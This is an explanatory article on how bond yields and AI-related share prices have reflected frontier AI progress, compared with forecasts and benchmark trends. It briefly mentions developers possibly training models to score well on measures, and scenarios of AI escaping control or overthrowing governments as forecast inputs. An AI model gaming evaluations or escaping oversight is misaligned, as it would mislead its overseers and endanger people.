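# How investors have priced frontier AI progress, and how that compares with the progress made

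## What does it mean for investors to price AI progress?

Investors price AI progress whenever they buy or sell an asset whose value depends on how far and how fast AI advances. Shares in chip makers and AI developers are the obvious examples. Long-term government bonds are another, because if AI changed the growth rate of the whole economy, it would also change how much people value a fixed payment thirty years away. Economists have tried to infer investors' beliefs about AI from the prices of such assets. The method is attractive, according to The Japan Times' *What the markets really think about AI* (2025), because prices pool the views of many people "who are risking money on their convictions".

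Much of this work concerns transformative AI, meaning AI with a large, lasting effect on economic growth or human survival. Investors also have views on smaller, nearer-term matters, such as next year's chip sales, and a single share price can reflect both.

### Payments and discount rates

Standard theory values an asset by the payments investors expect from it, and gives a distant payment less weight than a near one, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Trendspotting in asset markets* (2013) explains in its account of that year's Nobel prize in economics. The discount rate is the annual percentage by which investors mark down future money. Two lines of arithmetic show how it works:

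- $100 expected in ten years, discounted at 5% a year, is worth 100 ÷ 1.05¹⁰ = $61.39 today.
- $150 expected in ten years, discounted at 10% a year, is worth 150 ÷ 1.10¹⁰ = $57.83 today.

The price fell even though the expected payment rose by half. The 5% in the example is close to an actual market rate, not adjusted for inflation. Ten-year US government debt returned 5.02% a year on 20 November 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares tumble 10% after blockbuster IPO, erase debut gains*. The 10% is only for illustration.

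Prices can also be wrong. Robert Shiller, one of the 2013 laureates, showed in 1981 that stock prices swing much more than the dividends companies later pay. Some economists attribute this to changes in how much risk investors will accept, others to over-optimism that better-informed traders cannot borrow enough to bet against. So "the market expects" means that the price is consistent with a certain belief, and it is usually consistent with others too.

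### What each kind of price can reveal

A bond promises fixed payments, and its yield is the annual return it offers at its current price. The yield falls when the price rises. If the price of the $61.39 claim above rose to $67.56, its yield would drop from 5% to 4%, or by 100 basis points (a basis point is one hundredth of a percentage point). MIT Sloan's *What the bond market has to say about generative AI* mistakenly reports that bond prices fell around AI releases. The research it describes found that yields fell, which means that prices rose.

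Companies can default, so their bond yields also include that risk. CoreWeave rents out computing capacity for AI. CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026) reports that the yield on its bonds due in 2031 rose to almost 18% on 25 November 2026 as their price sank. A yield that high reflects lenders' doubt that demand for AI computing will cover the firm's debts, and it gives very little information about what AI will do to the economy in 2040.

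To see whether investors are pricing AI progress, economists look at real interest rates, which are interest rates minus expected inflation. One measure of real rates is the yield on Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS), a type of US government bond. US Treasury's *Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS)* explains that the government adjusts the sum it owes in line with consumer prices and pays a fixed rate on the adjusted sum. In theory, investors who expect to be much richer, or who doubt they will survive, have less reason to save, so real rates should rise.

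A share is a claim on part of a company's profits. The share prices of chip makers depend heavily on expected capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lived assets, here mostly data centres and chips. People disagree about whether these prices also reveal AI timelines, meaning forecasts of when AI will reach a stated capability. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish call trying to infer timelines from share prices futile in an appendix to their essay *AGI and the EMH*. An AI that escaped human control would wipe out shareholders along with everyone else, so expecting one would not make shares more valuable. A government might seize the gains from an AI that stayed under control. The company closest to building it might have no publicly traded shares. And faster growth could raise the rate at which investors discount future profits by more than it raised those profits.

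One commenter on the appendix replied that chip makers are mostly public companies, that private rivals would struggle to displace them, and that Nvidia's shares had gained about 161% in less than a year. These points support using chip stocks to gauge near-term demand for AI hardware, but they give less support for using them to predict when transformative AI will arrive, since a chip boom is compatible with almost any date.

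The objection about private companies has since weakened. Until recently, the main independent developers had only private valuations, which come from occasional negotiated deals. A few investors buy shares, and the price per share is multiplied by the firm's total number of shares to value the whole firm. This figure reflects what willing backers believed on one day, and sceptics have no easy way to bet against it. A stock market listing lets the public trade the shares and produces a new price every trading day. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, began trading on 19 November 2026, the first frontier developer to do so, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* describes it as a widely used proxy for the whole sector.

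Headlines use two different totals for the value of such companies. Market value counts the shares outstanding, while the fully diluted valuation counts all the company's shares, including those it has promised to staff as options and grants. At $91.24 a share, Anthropic had a market value of $1.2 trillion and a fully diluted valuation of about $1.7 trillion, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade*.

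A consensus forecast is the average of analysts' published estimates for a company's revenue, profit or spending. It shows what investors already expect, which helps explain how a share price reacts to results that look good or bad in isolation. Ambarella, a small AI chip firm, lost 20.9% of its value in late November 2026 after it predicted quarterly revenue below analysts' estimates.

### Capability, earnings and discounting

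People who say the market expects a lot from AI may be referring to any of three investor beliefs. The first is about capability, or how good models will be and when. The second is about earnings, or how much money AI will bring in and whether developers, chip makers, customers or governments will end up with it. The third is about discounting, or how much investors value future money compared with money now.

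Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, begin with the problem that enthusiasm for AI shares might reflect a belief that AI will transform living standards, or only a belief in profits that never spread widely. They study US government bonds because the payments on these bonds do not depend on anyone's profits. A change in a bond's price therefore points to a change in discounting, while a share price can move because of changes in either discounting or expected profits.

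Earnings can disappoint without any news about what AI will be able to do in ten years. On 4 December 2026, Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom each fell around 8% in morning trading after a report that OpenAI's annualised revenue had stayed at $50 billion for two months, nearly 20% below its target for the quarter. NDTV Profit's *Is AI Boom Hitting A Wall?* explains that OpenAI is one of the largest buyers of AI computing, and that a customer whose sales stall may not keep its promises to buy more.

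### Measuring capability

Identifying when prices diverge from capability requires a measure of capability that does not come from prices. The usual one is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks used to score and compare models. *AI Measurement Science* argues that a model's average accuracy reveals little about where it fails or how its skills carry over beyond the test. Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve, because a test on which every good model scores 98% cannot rank them.

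The research group Epoch AI built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to get round the second problem. It merges many benchmarks (41 of them, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*) into one score per model, using the models that have taken several benchmarks to work out which benchmarks are harder. The statistics come from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

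1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope sets how quickly the score changes as capability rises above or falls below that level. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which both have a difficulty of 145.4. ARC-AGI has the steeper slope, so a model with a capability of 150 should score 72% on ARC-AGI and 59% on WeirdML.

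The index's zero point and unit size are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. On that scale, GPT-4, from March 2023, scores 126 and Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, scores 162. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* questions whether the tests share a single order of difficulty, because some are trivial for people and hard for AI. The index also doesn't measure what customers will pay.

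A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability publicly available at the time. Leading developers set that frontier with their best models, and following developers reach the same level later. The capability lag is the time between a leading model reaching a score and a follower's model matching it. Anyone can download the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. News reports often call these models "open-source". Closed models, such as Claude and ChatGPT, are available only through their developer's service.

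### A better model and lower prices

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights later that month. *China just erased America's AI lead* (Axios, 2026) reported that American companies and officials had been relying on estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. Kimi K3 scored 157 on the Epoch index. The first model to pass that level was OpenAI's closed GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March, so the lag was a little over four months. Epoch's 90% interval for Kimi K3 is 154.7 to 159.7, which would give a lag of about seven months at the low end and about three at the high end. Artificial Analysis (2026) placed the model third on its own index, on a par with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and behind Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

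The next day Taiwan's main stock index closed down more than 6% and Japan's market lost 4%, according to Towfighi and Isidore (2026), *Nasdaq sinks 2%, Asian stocks drop on concerns over Chinese AI advances*. An index of semiconductor stocks fell 10% that week, its steepest weekly drop since April 2025, according to Mint's *China's moonshot AI adds to chip investors' worries*.

The fall makes sense once capability is distinguished from earnings. Kimi K3 cost 40% less than Opus 4.8, and customers would soon be able to run it themselves. Developers facing such a rival may have to charge less, which would leave them less money for data centres and mean fewer orders for chip makers. The lost profit goes to customers, who pay less for the same work, but it is no longer reflected in the share prices. However, the surprise was how fast a follower had caught up, as the frontier itself did not advance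 that day.

Chip stocks had already been falling for weeks before 16 July on doubts about whether AI revenue could justify their prices. *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026) charts a 47.5% drop in Nvidia's shares between 6 October and 20 November 2026, and the same caution applies there. Models kept improving during that time, but investors were also reacting to the removal of Nvidia's chief executive.

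### Event studies and their weakness

Economists address this problem with event studies, which compare price changes around chosen dates with price changes at other times. The textbook chapter *Event studies* traces the method's present form to work in the late 1960s on earnings announcements and stock splits. The stock-split study, by Eugene Fama and three colleagues, found that prices adjusted to the news very quickly. The method relies on that finding, because a window of a few days or weeks is useful only if investors react within it.

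Andrews and Farboodi list 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They estimate the total change in bond yields from 30 trading days before a release to 30 trading days after it. Then they repeat the calculation 5,000 times, each time with new random dates that match the number of real releases in each calendar year. If the change around the real dates is larger than almost all the changes around the random ones, chance is a poor explanation.

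A share price's reaction to news reflects how much the news changed investors' beliefs, so it leaves out whatever they already expected. In early 2023 another commenter on Chow and colleagues' appendix estimated that Microsoft's planned investment in OpenAI might add about 60% to Microsoft's value. When Microsoft confirmed the deal, its shares rose about 1%, an ordinary day's movement, probably because investors had already allowed for the investment.

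The main weakness is that other news arrives on the same days. On 17 July 2026, the day after Kimi K3 came out, oil rose above $85 a barrel following American attacks in Iran, Netflix fell 7.3% on its weakest revenue growth in years, and some traders were taking profits before the chip makers' earnings reports. No calculation using that day alone can show how much each of these causes contributed to the losses. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, days after Silicon Valley Bank failed. A bank failure can lead investors to buy safe government bonds, which pushes yields down whatever they think of AI.

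Averaging over many releases helps separate their effect from that of unrelated news, provided that such news does not tend to arrive together with the releases. It helps less when releases are close together. Sixteen of the 30 dates are in 2025, and every trading day of that year was within 30 trading days of at least one release, so 2025 has no quiet period to use as a comparison. Andrews and Farboodi use a regression to separate the effects of overlapping windows, and they acknowledge that this fully works only if yields respond to every release in the same way. News can also leak before a release. The evaluation group METR had access to OpenAI's GPT-4.5 a week before the public did, and a study that measured from release day would miss any trading on what early users learned. A longer window captures more of this early trading but also more unrelated news.

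## Has AI progress been faster or slower than forecast?

On tests of capability, AI has mostly progressed faster than forecasters expected. In 2022, forecasters gave low odds to scores that models reached by 2025, and in 2026 models solved mathematical problems that some forecasters had expected to be solved in the 2030s. Forecasts about what AI would do outside tests have a more mixed record, and some well-known ones predicted faster progress than occurred. Dated forecasts help in judging prices because they show what informed people expected before the results came in.

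### A tournament in 2022

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, ran a forecasting tournament for 169 people. Some were experts in AI and other fields, and others were superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in earlier contests. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions now have answers.

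In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Both groups also underestimated scores on the benchmarks MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (reading long passages). Across all four questions, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

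An event with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 tries, so the Olympiad result alone proves little. The forecasters underestimated AI progress in all four cases, but these misses probably share a cause, the rapid improvement of language models, so they are closer to one large error than to four separate ones. The forecasters were too optimistic about at least one other technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable power to cost $4.50 a kilogram or less by 2024, but it cost $7.50.

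Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median forecast was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but the institute found no evidence that it beat the trend rule either. The institute also found almost no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk, so the experts' greater accuracy on the AI questions is weak evidence for their views about 2050.

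### One year ahead

Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, 421 people forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025, in a survey described in AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025). Most heard of it through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which gave late respondents an advantage. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median forecasts with the outcomes:

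| Benchmark | Tasks | Best score before o3 | Median forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench | Machine learning research (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software faults | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

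Forecasters were almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too low on two, and too high on SWE-bench Verified. They missed on Cybench partly because many respondents thought developers would avoid publishing high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny.

The survey also covered revenue and public opinion. The median respondent expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but they reached $30.4 billion. An out-of-date starting figure in the survey explains some of the gap. Respondents expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who placed third, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts had been somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue.

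Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored no better than those who expected them later. Investors could therefore forecast next year's benchmark scores well and still have little idea whether transformative AI is five years away or thirty.

### Expert panels in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters every month through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In April and May 2026, it asked them to forecast the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The best model at the time managed 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). On 8 May,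 while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This result passed the public's year-end forecast and nearly reached the experts' more than seven months early.

The panel's long-run views have moved much less. In 2025 and again in this round, the institute asked panellists to rate AI's impact by 2040 on a scale where credit cards score 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

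The institute also asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as a commercial system that outperforms the top tenth of professionals at nearly all useful desk work, for at most five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming such a system does exist by then, the experts' median date was 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. Superforecasters, who were more sceptical than the experts in 2022, now gave an earlier median date of 2047.

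### The Capabilities Index trend

Trend extrapolation did well in the 2022 tournament, so it is a reasonable baseline for judging progress since then. Epoch AI fits a straight line through the 13 models that set new highs on the Capabilities Index between September 2024 and June 2026. The line starts with OpenAI's first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and rises 14 points a year.

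One of those models, o1-mini, came out on 12 September 2024 and scored 136.6. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, 2.16 years later. A line starting at o1-mini would by then have reached

136.6 + 14 × 2.16 ≈ 166.8.

Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, about 7 points higher. At 14 points a year, that is roughly six months of progress ahead of schedule.

Epoch AI's fitted line does not pass exactly through o1-mini. The line is at about 168 on the same date, which reduces the lead to about five months. Its 90% range is about 164 to 174, and Claude Fable 5.2 is at the top of that range.

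The size of the lead is also uncertain because Epoch AI re-estimates the index as it adds models and benchmarks, which shifts most old scores. The line uses scores from 1 September 2026, while the 174 comes from a later calculation. The starting point is uncertain too, since o1-mini's 90% range runs from 133 to 138.

A much larger surprise came in September 2024, when the frontier score began rising faster. Before then it had risen by about 6 points a year. At that rate, it would have gone from GPT-4's 126 in March 2023 to about 148 in November 2026, but OpenAI passed 148 with GPT-5 in August 2025. GPT-5 disappointed many people at its release, but its score of 150 was almost exactly on the new, steeper trend line.

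### Mathematics in 2026

Forecasters made their most striking errors about mathematics. Tier 4, the hardest section of the FrontierMath benchmark, contains research-level problems whose answers a computer can check. The best model solved about 5% of them in July 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% of a revised version in September 2026.

During August and September 2025, LEAP asked 277 experts when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. Each of the seven problems carries a $1 million prize, and mathematicians had solved only one in 25 years. The median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). Several doubters cited the low scores on Tier 4. Others cited the prize rules, which require at least two years between publication and an award. The figures for 2027 and 2030 therefore partly reflect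 the wait before an award, and they understate how likely the panel thought a proof was.

Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, had similar questions. In November 2025, 230 forecasters gave a 38% chance on *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020). *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (Metaculus, 2024) was stricter, requiring an AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. Its median date in June 2026 was December 2035, but only 17 people had answered.

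Three months later, OpenAI announced a solution to one of the problems. Its internal model took 88 hours to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* notes that this was only the second Millennium problem anyone had solved.

On 6 October OpenAI released solutions to at least 372 of the about 4,000 open problems it had given its agents, or around 9%. The AI blogger Zvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, reports that these included 90 of the top 500 in one ranking of open problems. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) says the average computing used was equivalent to about three hours of reasoning by the company's public models. OpenAI has not said which problems its agents failed to solve, so outsiders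 cannot tell what kinds of mathematics remain hard for the agents.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how prime numbers are spread. He published the proof on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Two independent groups confirmed it the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026). Zvi, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that a week earlier forecasters still expected the result in 2035.

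Some forecasts were more accurate. In late 2025 Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, predicted in Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems* that AI would sweep through thousands of conjectures "in the next few years", including a few high-profile ones. Hundreds were resolved within a year. In January 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that his company and a team of mathematicians would solve a Millennium problem, later identified as Navier–Stokes, within a year or a year and a half. His forecast missed by only a couple of months, although a rival company solved the problem first.

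### Forecasts that ran too fast

Forecasts that were too optimistic mostly overestimated how far a skill would extend beyond the test. In 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Grant Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos, whether an AI that could win Olympiad gold would simply be AGI. Sanderson replied that it would be one more benchmark. Patel recounts in *Grant Sanderson* that by the time the two spoke again in 2026, AI had won gold and he agreed that Sanderson had been right.

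Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, forecast that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. He says this came true inside Anthropic and that people read too much into the claim. Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, still calls the prediction clearly wrong because it did not hold across the industry in that time. Such a forecast is more likely to come true at a company full of AI specialists than at other employers, which adopt the tools more slowly.

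In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, a superforecaster compares AI to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly. His example is self-driving cars, which need approval from one city and regulator after another, however well they drive.

In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson argues that recent AI gains are mostly in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answer, and that AI has had little effect on most other jobs. He adds that if AI had made programmers much more productive, their total pay should have risen noticeably, and it has not. The pay argument assumes that customers buy much more software when it gets cheaper. If they buy only a little more, total pay can stay flat or fall even as each programmer produces more.

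It is still unclear whether skill at mathematics carries over to open-ended work. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* leaves open the possibility that models could prove the hardest theorems and still struggle to plan a wedding. This matters to investors because firms spend far more on open-ended work than on proofs.

### Who changed their timelines in 2026

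Earlier in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. On 13 November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) forecast that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030. Patel argues that AI research, like mathematics, produces results a machine can check, so AI may improve at it as quickly as it has at mathematics. Automated researchers would then speed up progress in everything else.

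In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, a reply to critics, Patel (2026) rejects the idea that a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work, because today's models learn poorly on the job. Patel's forecast depends on automated research removing that weakness.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, has even shorter timelines. He gives a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow a government will exist within a year, according to Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026). The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that already expected fast progress, shortened its timelines only slightly in the summer (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

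Others changed their views less, or not at all. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, had argued that AI will change the economy gradually, as earlier technologies did. Narayanan (2026) defended that view in *What will be left for us to work on?* in July, before the largest mathematical results, but allowed that self-improving AI could one day overturn it. Hanson doubts even the evidence that progress has accelerated. METR recently found that Anthropic's rate of progress on key measures had roughly doubled, but Hanson lists other possible explanations, such as a one-time jump or developers training their models to do well on those measures.

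The researcher Ege Erdil also continued to forecast a longer timeline. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) hosted a discussion on 27 November between Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. This may be earlier than his previous forecast, since Epoch AI wrote at the start of the year that he had argued for timelines of several decades.

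Their forecasts for 2027 will be easier to check. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any game sold on Steam, the largest online shop for computer games, and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed.

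## What should interest rates do if investors expect transformative AI?

Investors who expect superintelligence within a few years have little reason to save for decades ahead, because they expect to be rich by then if the AI goes well and dead if it goes badly. In January 2023 Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, in *AGI and the EMH*, used this idea to test what investors believe. (EMH is the efficient market hypothesis, that prices already reflect all public information.) They argued that if investors expected transformative AI soon, they would save less, and long-term real interest rates would be high. Real rates were low, so they concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or the market was wrong.

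### Why expecting riches or extinction raises real rates

Interest rates have to be high enough to persuade some people to put off spending so that others can borrow. People who expect their incomes to grow tenfold in 15 years would get more from an extra $1,000 now than later, so they save less, and some of them borrow. The real rate then rises until enough people are willing to lend. Expecting extinction has the same effect, because people have no reason to save money that they won't live to spend.

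Economists summarise the argument in a formula called the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + δ + γg

- r is the real interest rate per year.
- ρ (rho) is impatience, or how much people prefer spending now simply because it is sooner.
- δ (delta) is the yearly chance of extinction.
- γ (gamma) is how much people dislike uneven consumption. If γ is 1, doubling what people consume halves the value to them of an extra dollar. If γ is 2, it cuts that value to a quarter.
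- g is the yearly growth of consumption.

Chow and colleagues include δ in ρ. They write γ as σ in the essay, but σ means 1/γ in the later paper.

If impatience is 1%, γ is 1 and there is no risk of extinction, growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. The essay uses 30% because researchers often define "explosive growth" that way. Real rates in its data had never exceeded 5%. The 30-year US real yield ended 2022 at 1.6%. In autumn 2021, Britain sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond with a real yield of −2.4%, so its buyers accepted a guaranteed loss of purchasing power.

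### Do real rates follow growth?

The argument depends on real rates rising with expected growth, but earlier studies mostly found a weak or even negative relationship between the two. Chow and colleagues attribute this to how those studies measured real rates. Most subtracted a forecast based on past inflation from ordinary bond yields, a method that is very inaccurate when inflation is changing fast.

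In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) used yields on inflation-linked bonds where those existed. For a larger sample from 89 countries, they subtracted professional forecasters' inflation predictions from ordinary ten-year yields. They adjusted both measures for the risk of government default.

In countries with inflation-linked bonds, each extra percentage point of expected growth was associated with a real interest rate about 0.6 points higher. In the larger sample, the figure was about 0.2. The researchers then compared changes in growth expectations with changes in real rates, which they consider more reliable, and the average estimate was 0.53. Every estimate was positive. Andrews and Farboodi report that the June 2026 version of the paper still finds a positive relationship between real rates and both expected growth and the growth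 that followed.

However, growth expectations explain at most about a quarter of the variation in real rates and 10% of the variation in changes in those rates. Chow and colleagues dropped cases where expected growth moved by more than half a point between surveys, though they say the estimates stay positive when those cases are included. A jump from 2% growth to 30% is 56 times as large as the biggest change they kept. The data support the direction of the effect, but its size in a growth explosion is an extrapolation.

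There is less evidence on how extinction risk affects interest rates, because nobody has a record of how that risk has changed over time. The best available studies are of people who learn that they will live longer or die sooner. When a new AIDS treatment reached parts of Malawi, people there expected to live longer, and they saved more and spent more on education. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which cuts life expectancy to around 60, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies show that people invest less when they expect a shorter life, but they do not measure how a threat to everyone would affect interest rates.

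### Long timelines or mistaken markets

Chow and colleagues estimated what interest rates would be if investors believed in short AI timelines. They put Ajeya Cotra's 2022 forecast into a version of the formula that allows for uncertainty. The forecast gave transformative AI a 2% chance of arriving each year until 2030, rising to 4% a year after 2036. They assumed that if it arrived, there was a 15% chance that everyone would die and an 85% chance that growth would jump to 30%. The resulting 30-year real rate was 5.9%, compared with 2.8% if transformative AI were impossible. A 50% chance of transformative AI by 2027 would have added 13 percentage points to the rate.

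The actual yield of 1.6% was below even the no-AI figure. Such simple models usually predict rates that are too high, so Chow and colleagues put more weight on the gap of about three percentage points between the two scenarios. They concluded that investors had not accepted Cotra's timelines, or any shorter ones.

One possible explanation in the essay is that investors are right and transformative AI is decades away. To support trusting markets, the essay cites the economist Armen Alchian. After the United States announced its hydrogen bomb tests in the 1950s, shares in lithium producers rose 461% while shares in producers of radioactive metals stayed flat. Alchian correctly inferred that the bomb contained lithium. But some people already knew what the bomb contained, whereas nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive, so prices may reveal much less about it.

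The other explanation is that investors are wrong, in which case there is a lot of money to make. Privately held US government debt was worth about $17 trillion. Its price falls by roughly 4% for each one-point rise in rates, so a three-point rise would cut its value by about $2 trillion. Chow and colleagues put the loss at about $1 trillion, counting only bonds with more than ten years to run. They advised anyone who believed in short timelines to bet on rising rates or to borrow now at low rates. Paul Christiano had written that he was betting, or had bet, against 30-year government bonds. Investors who believe in short timelines may still have reasons not to make such a bet, including that nobody can collect on it after extinction.

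### What a 10% chance does to a yield

A third possibility is that investors take transformative AI seriously but think it fairly unlikely. A worked example shows why a bond yield can't rule this out.

If impatience is 1%, γ is 1, growth stays at 2% a year and there is no extinction risk, the yield is 3%. With continuous compounding, a bond that pays $100, adjusted for inflation, in 30 years then costs 100 × e^(−0.03 × 30) = $40.66 today.

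Now suppose investors are certain that growth will jump to 30% after ten years and stay there. Average growth over the 30 years is

(10 × 2% + 20 × 30%) ÷ 30 ≈ 20.7%,

which makes the yield about 21.7%. People would end up almost 500 times as rich as they are today, and $100 would mean so little to them that the bond would cost only 15 cents.

If investors think the jump has a 10% chance of happening, the price is a weighted average of the two prices above:

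0.9 × $40.66 + 0.1 × $0.15 = $36.61.

A bond at that price yields 3.35%. The calculation averages prices because investors buy the bond at a price. Averaging the two yields would instead give 4.9%. The table repeats the calculation for other probabilities.

| Chance of the jump | Price of the bond | Part of the price from the world without a jump | 30-year real yield |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | $40.66 | $40.66 | 3.0% |
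| 10% | $36.61 | $36.59 | 3.35% |
| 50% | $20.40 | $20.33 | 5.3% |
| 90% | $4.20 | $4.07 | 10.6% |
| 100% | $0.15 | $0 | 21.7% |

Almost all of the bond's value comes from the case without a jump, because people would still find $100 useful then. A 10% chance of a jump can lower the price by at most a tenth, however fast the economy grows afterwards. A jump with probability p can add at most −ln(1 − p) ÷ 30 to a 30-year yield, which is 0.35 percentage points when p is 10%.

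A 10% chance of extinction within the 30 years would also lower the price by a tenth, which is nearly the same effect as a 10% chance of explosive growth. This is why Chow and colleagues found that their 30-year rate depended little on whether the AI was friendly. It rose only from 5.8% to 6.3% when they raised the chance that AI would kill everyone from 0% to 100%.

Their own results show the same insensitivity to modest probabilities. A 10% chance of transformative AI by 2043 added only half a point to the 30-year rate, and a 20% chance added 1.1 points. Their method is good at detecting investors who are confident in short timelines, but poor at distinguishing those who give transformative AI a 10% chance from those who have never thought about it, since a change in central bank policy can easily move the rate by half a point.

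### Why good news about AI might lower rates

The Ramsey rule treats the whole economy as one household with a predictable future. Andrews and Farboodi gave economists good reason to question this when they found that government bond yields tend to fall around the release of new AI models. Several theories now explain how faster AI progress could leave rates unchanged or push them down.

**Precautionary saving.** People save more when they are less sure how well off they will be. If uncertainty about growth follows a bell curve, the formula gains an extra term:

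r = ρ + γg − ½γ²V

Here V is the annual variance of consumption growth, and δ is zero. Uncertainty about the average growth rate affects the 30-year yield far more than ordinary booms and recessions do, because it compounds over the 30 years. Suppose investors expect average growth of 2%, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. With γ at 1, the 30-year yield is 2.85%. If AI news then raises expected growth to 2.5% and the standard deviation to 2.5 points, the yield falls to 2.56%, even though investors expect faster growth.

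The bond manager PIMCO thinks something like this is happening to households that fear AI will take their jobs. In the late 1990s, estimates of the long-run real rate rose along with productivity, but PIMCO notes that the gains from that technology were widespread, whereas share prices suggest that the gains from AI will go to a much smaller group. A disaster short of extinction would have a similar effect, since people would want savings to fall back on. Andrews and Farboodi tested a simple version of the uncertainty explanation and found that it accounted for very little of the fall in yields, although they consider some of the model's assumptions implausible.

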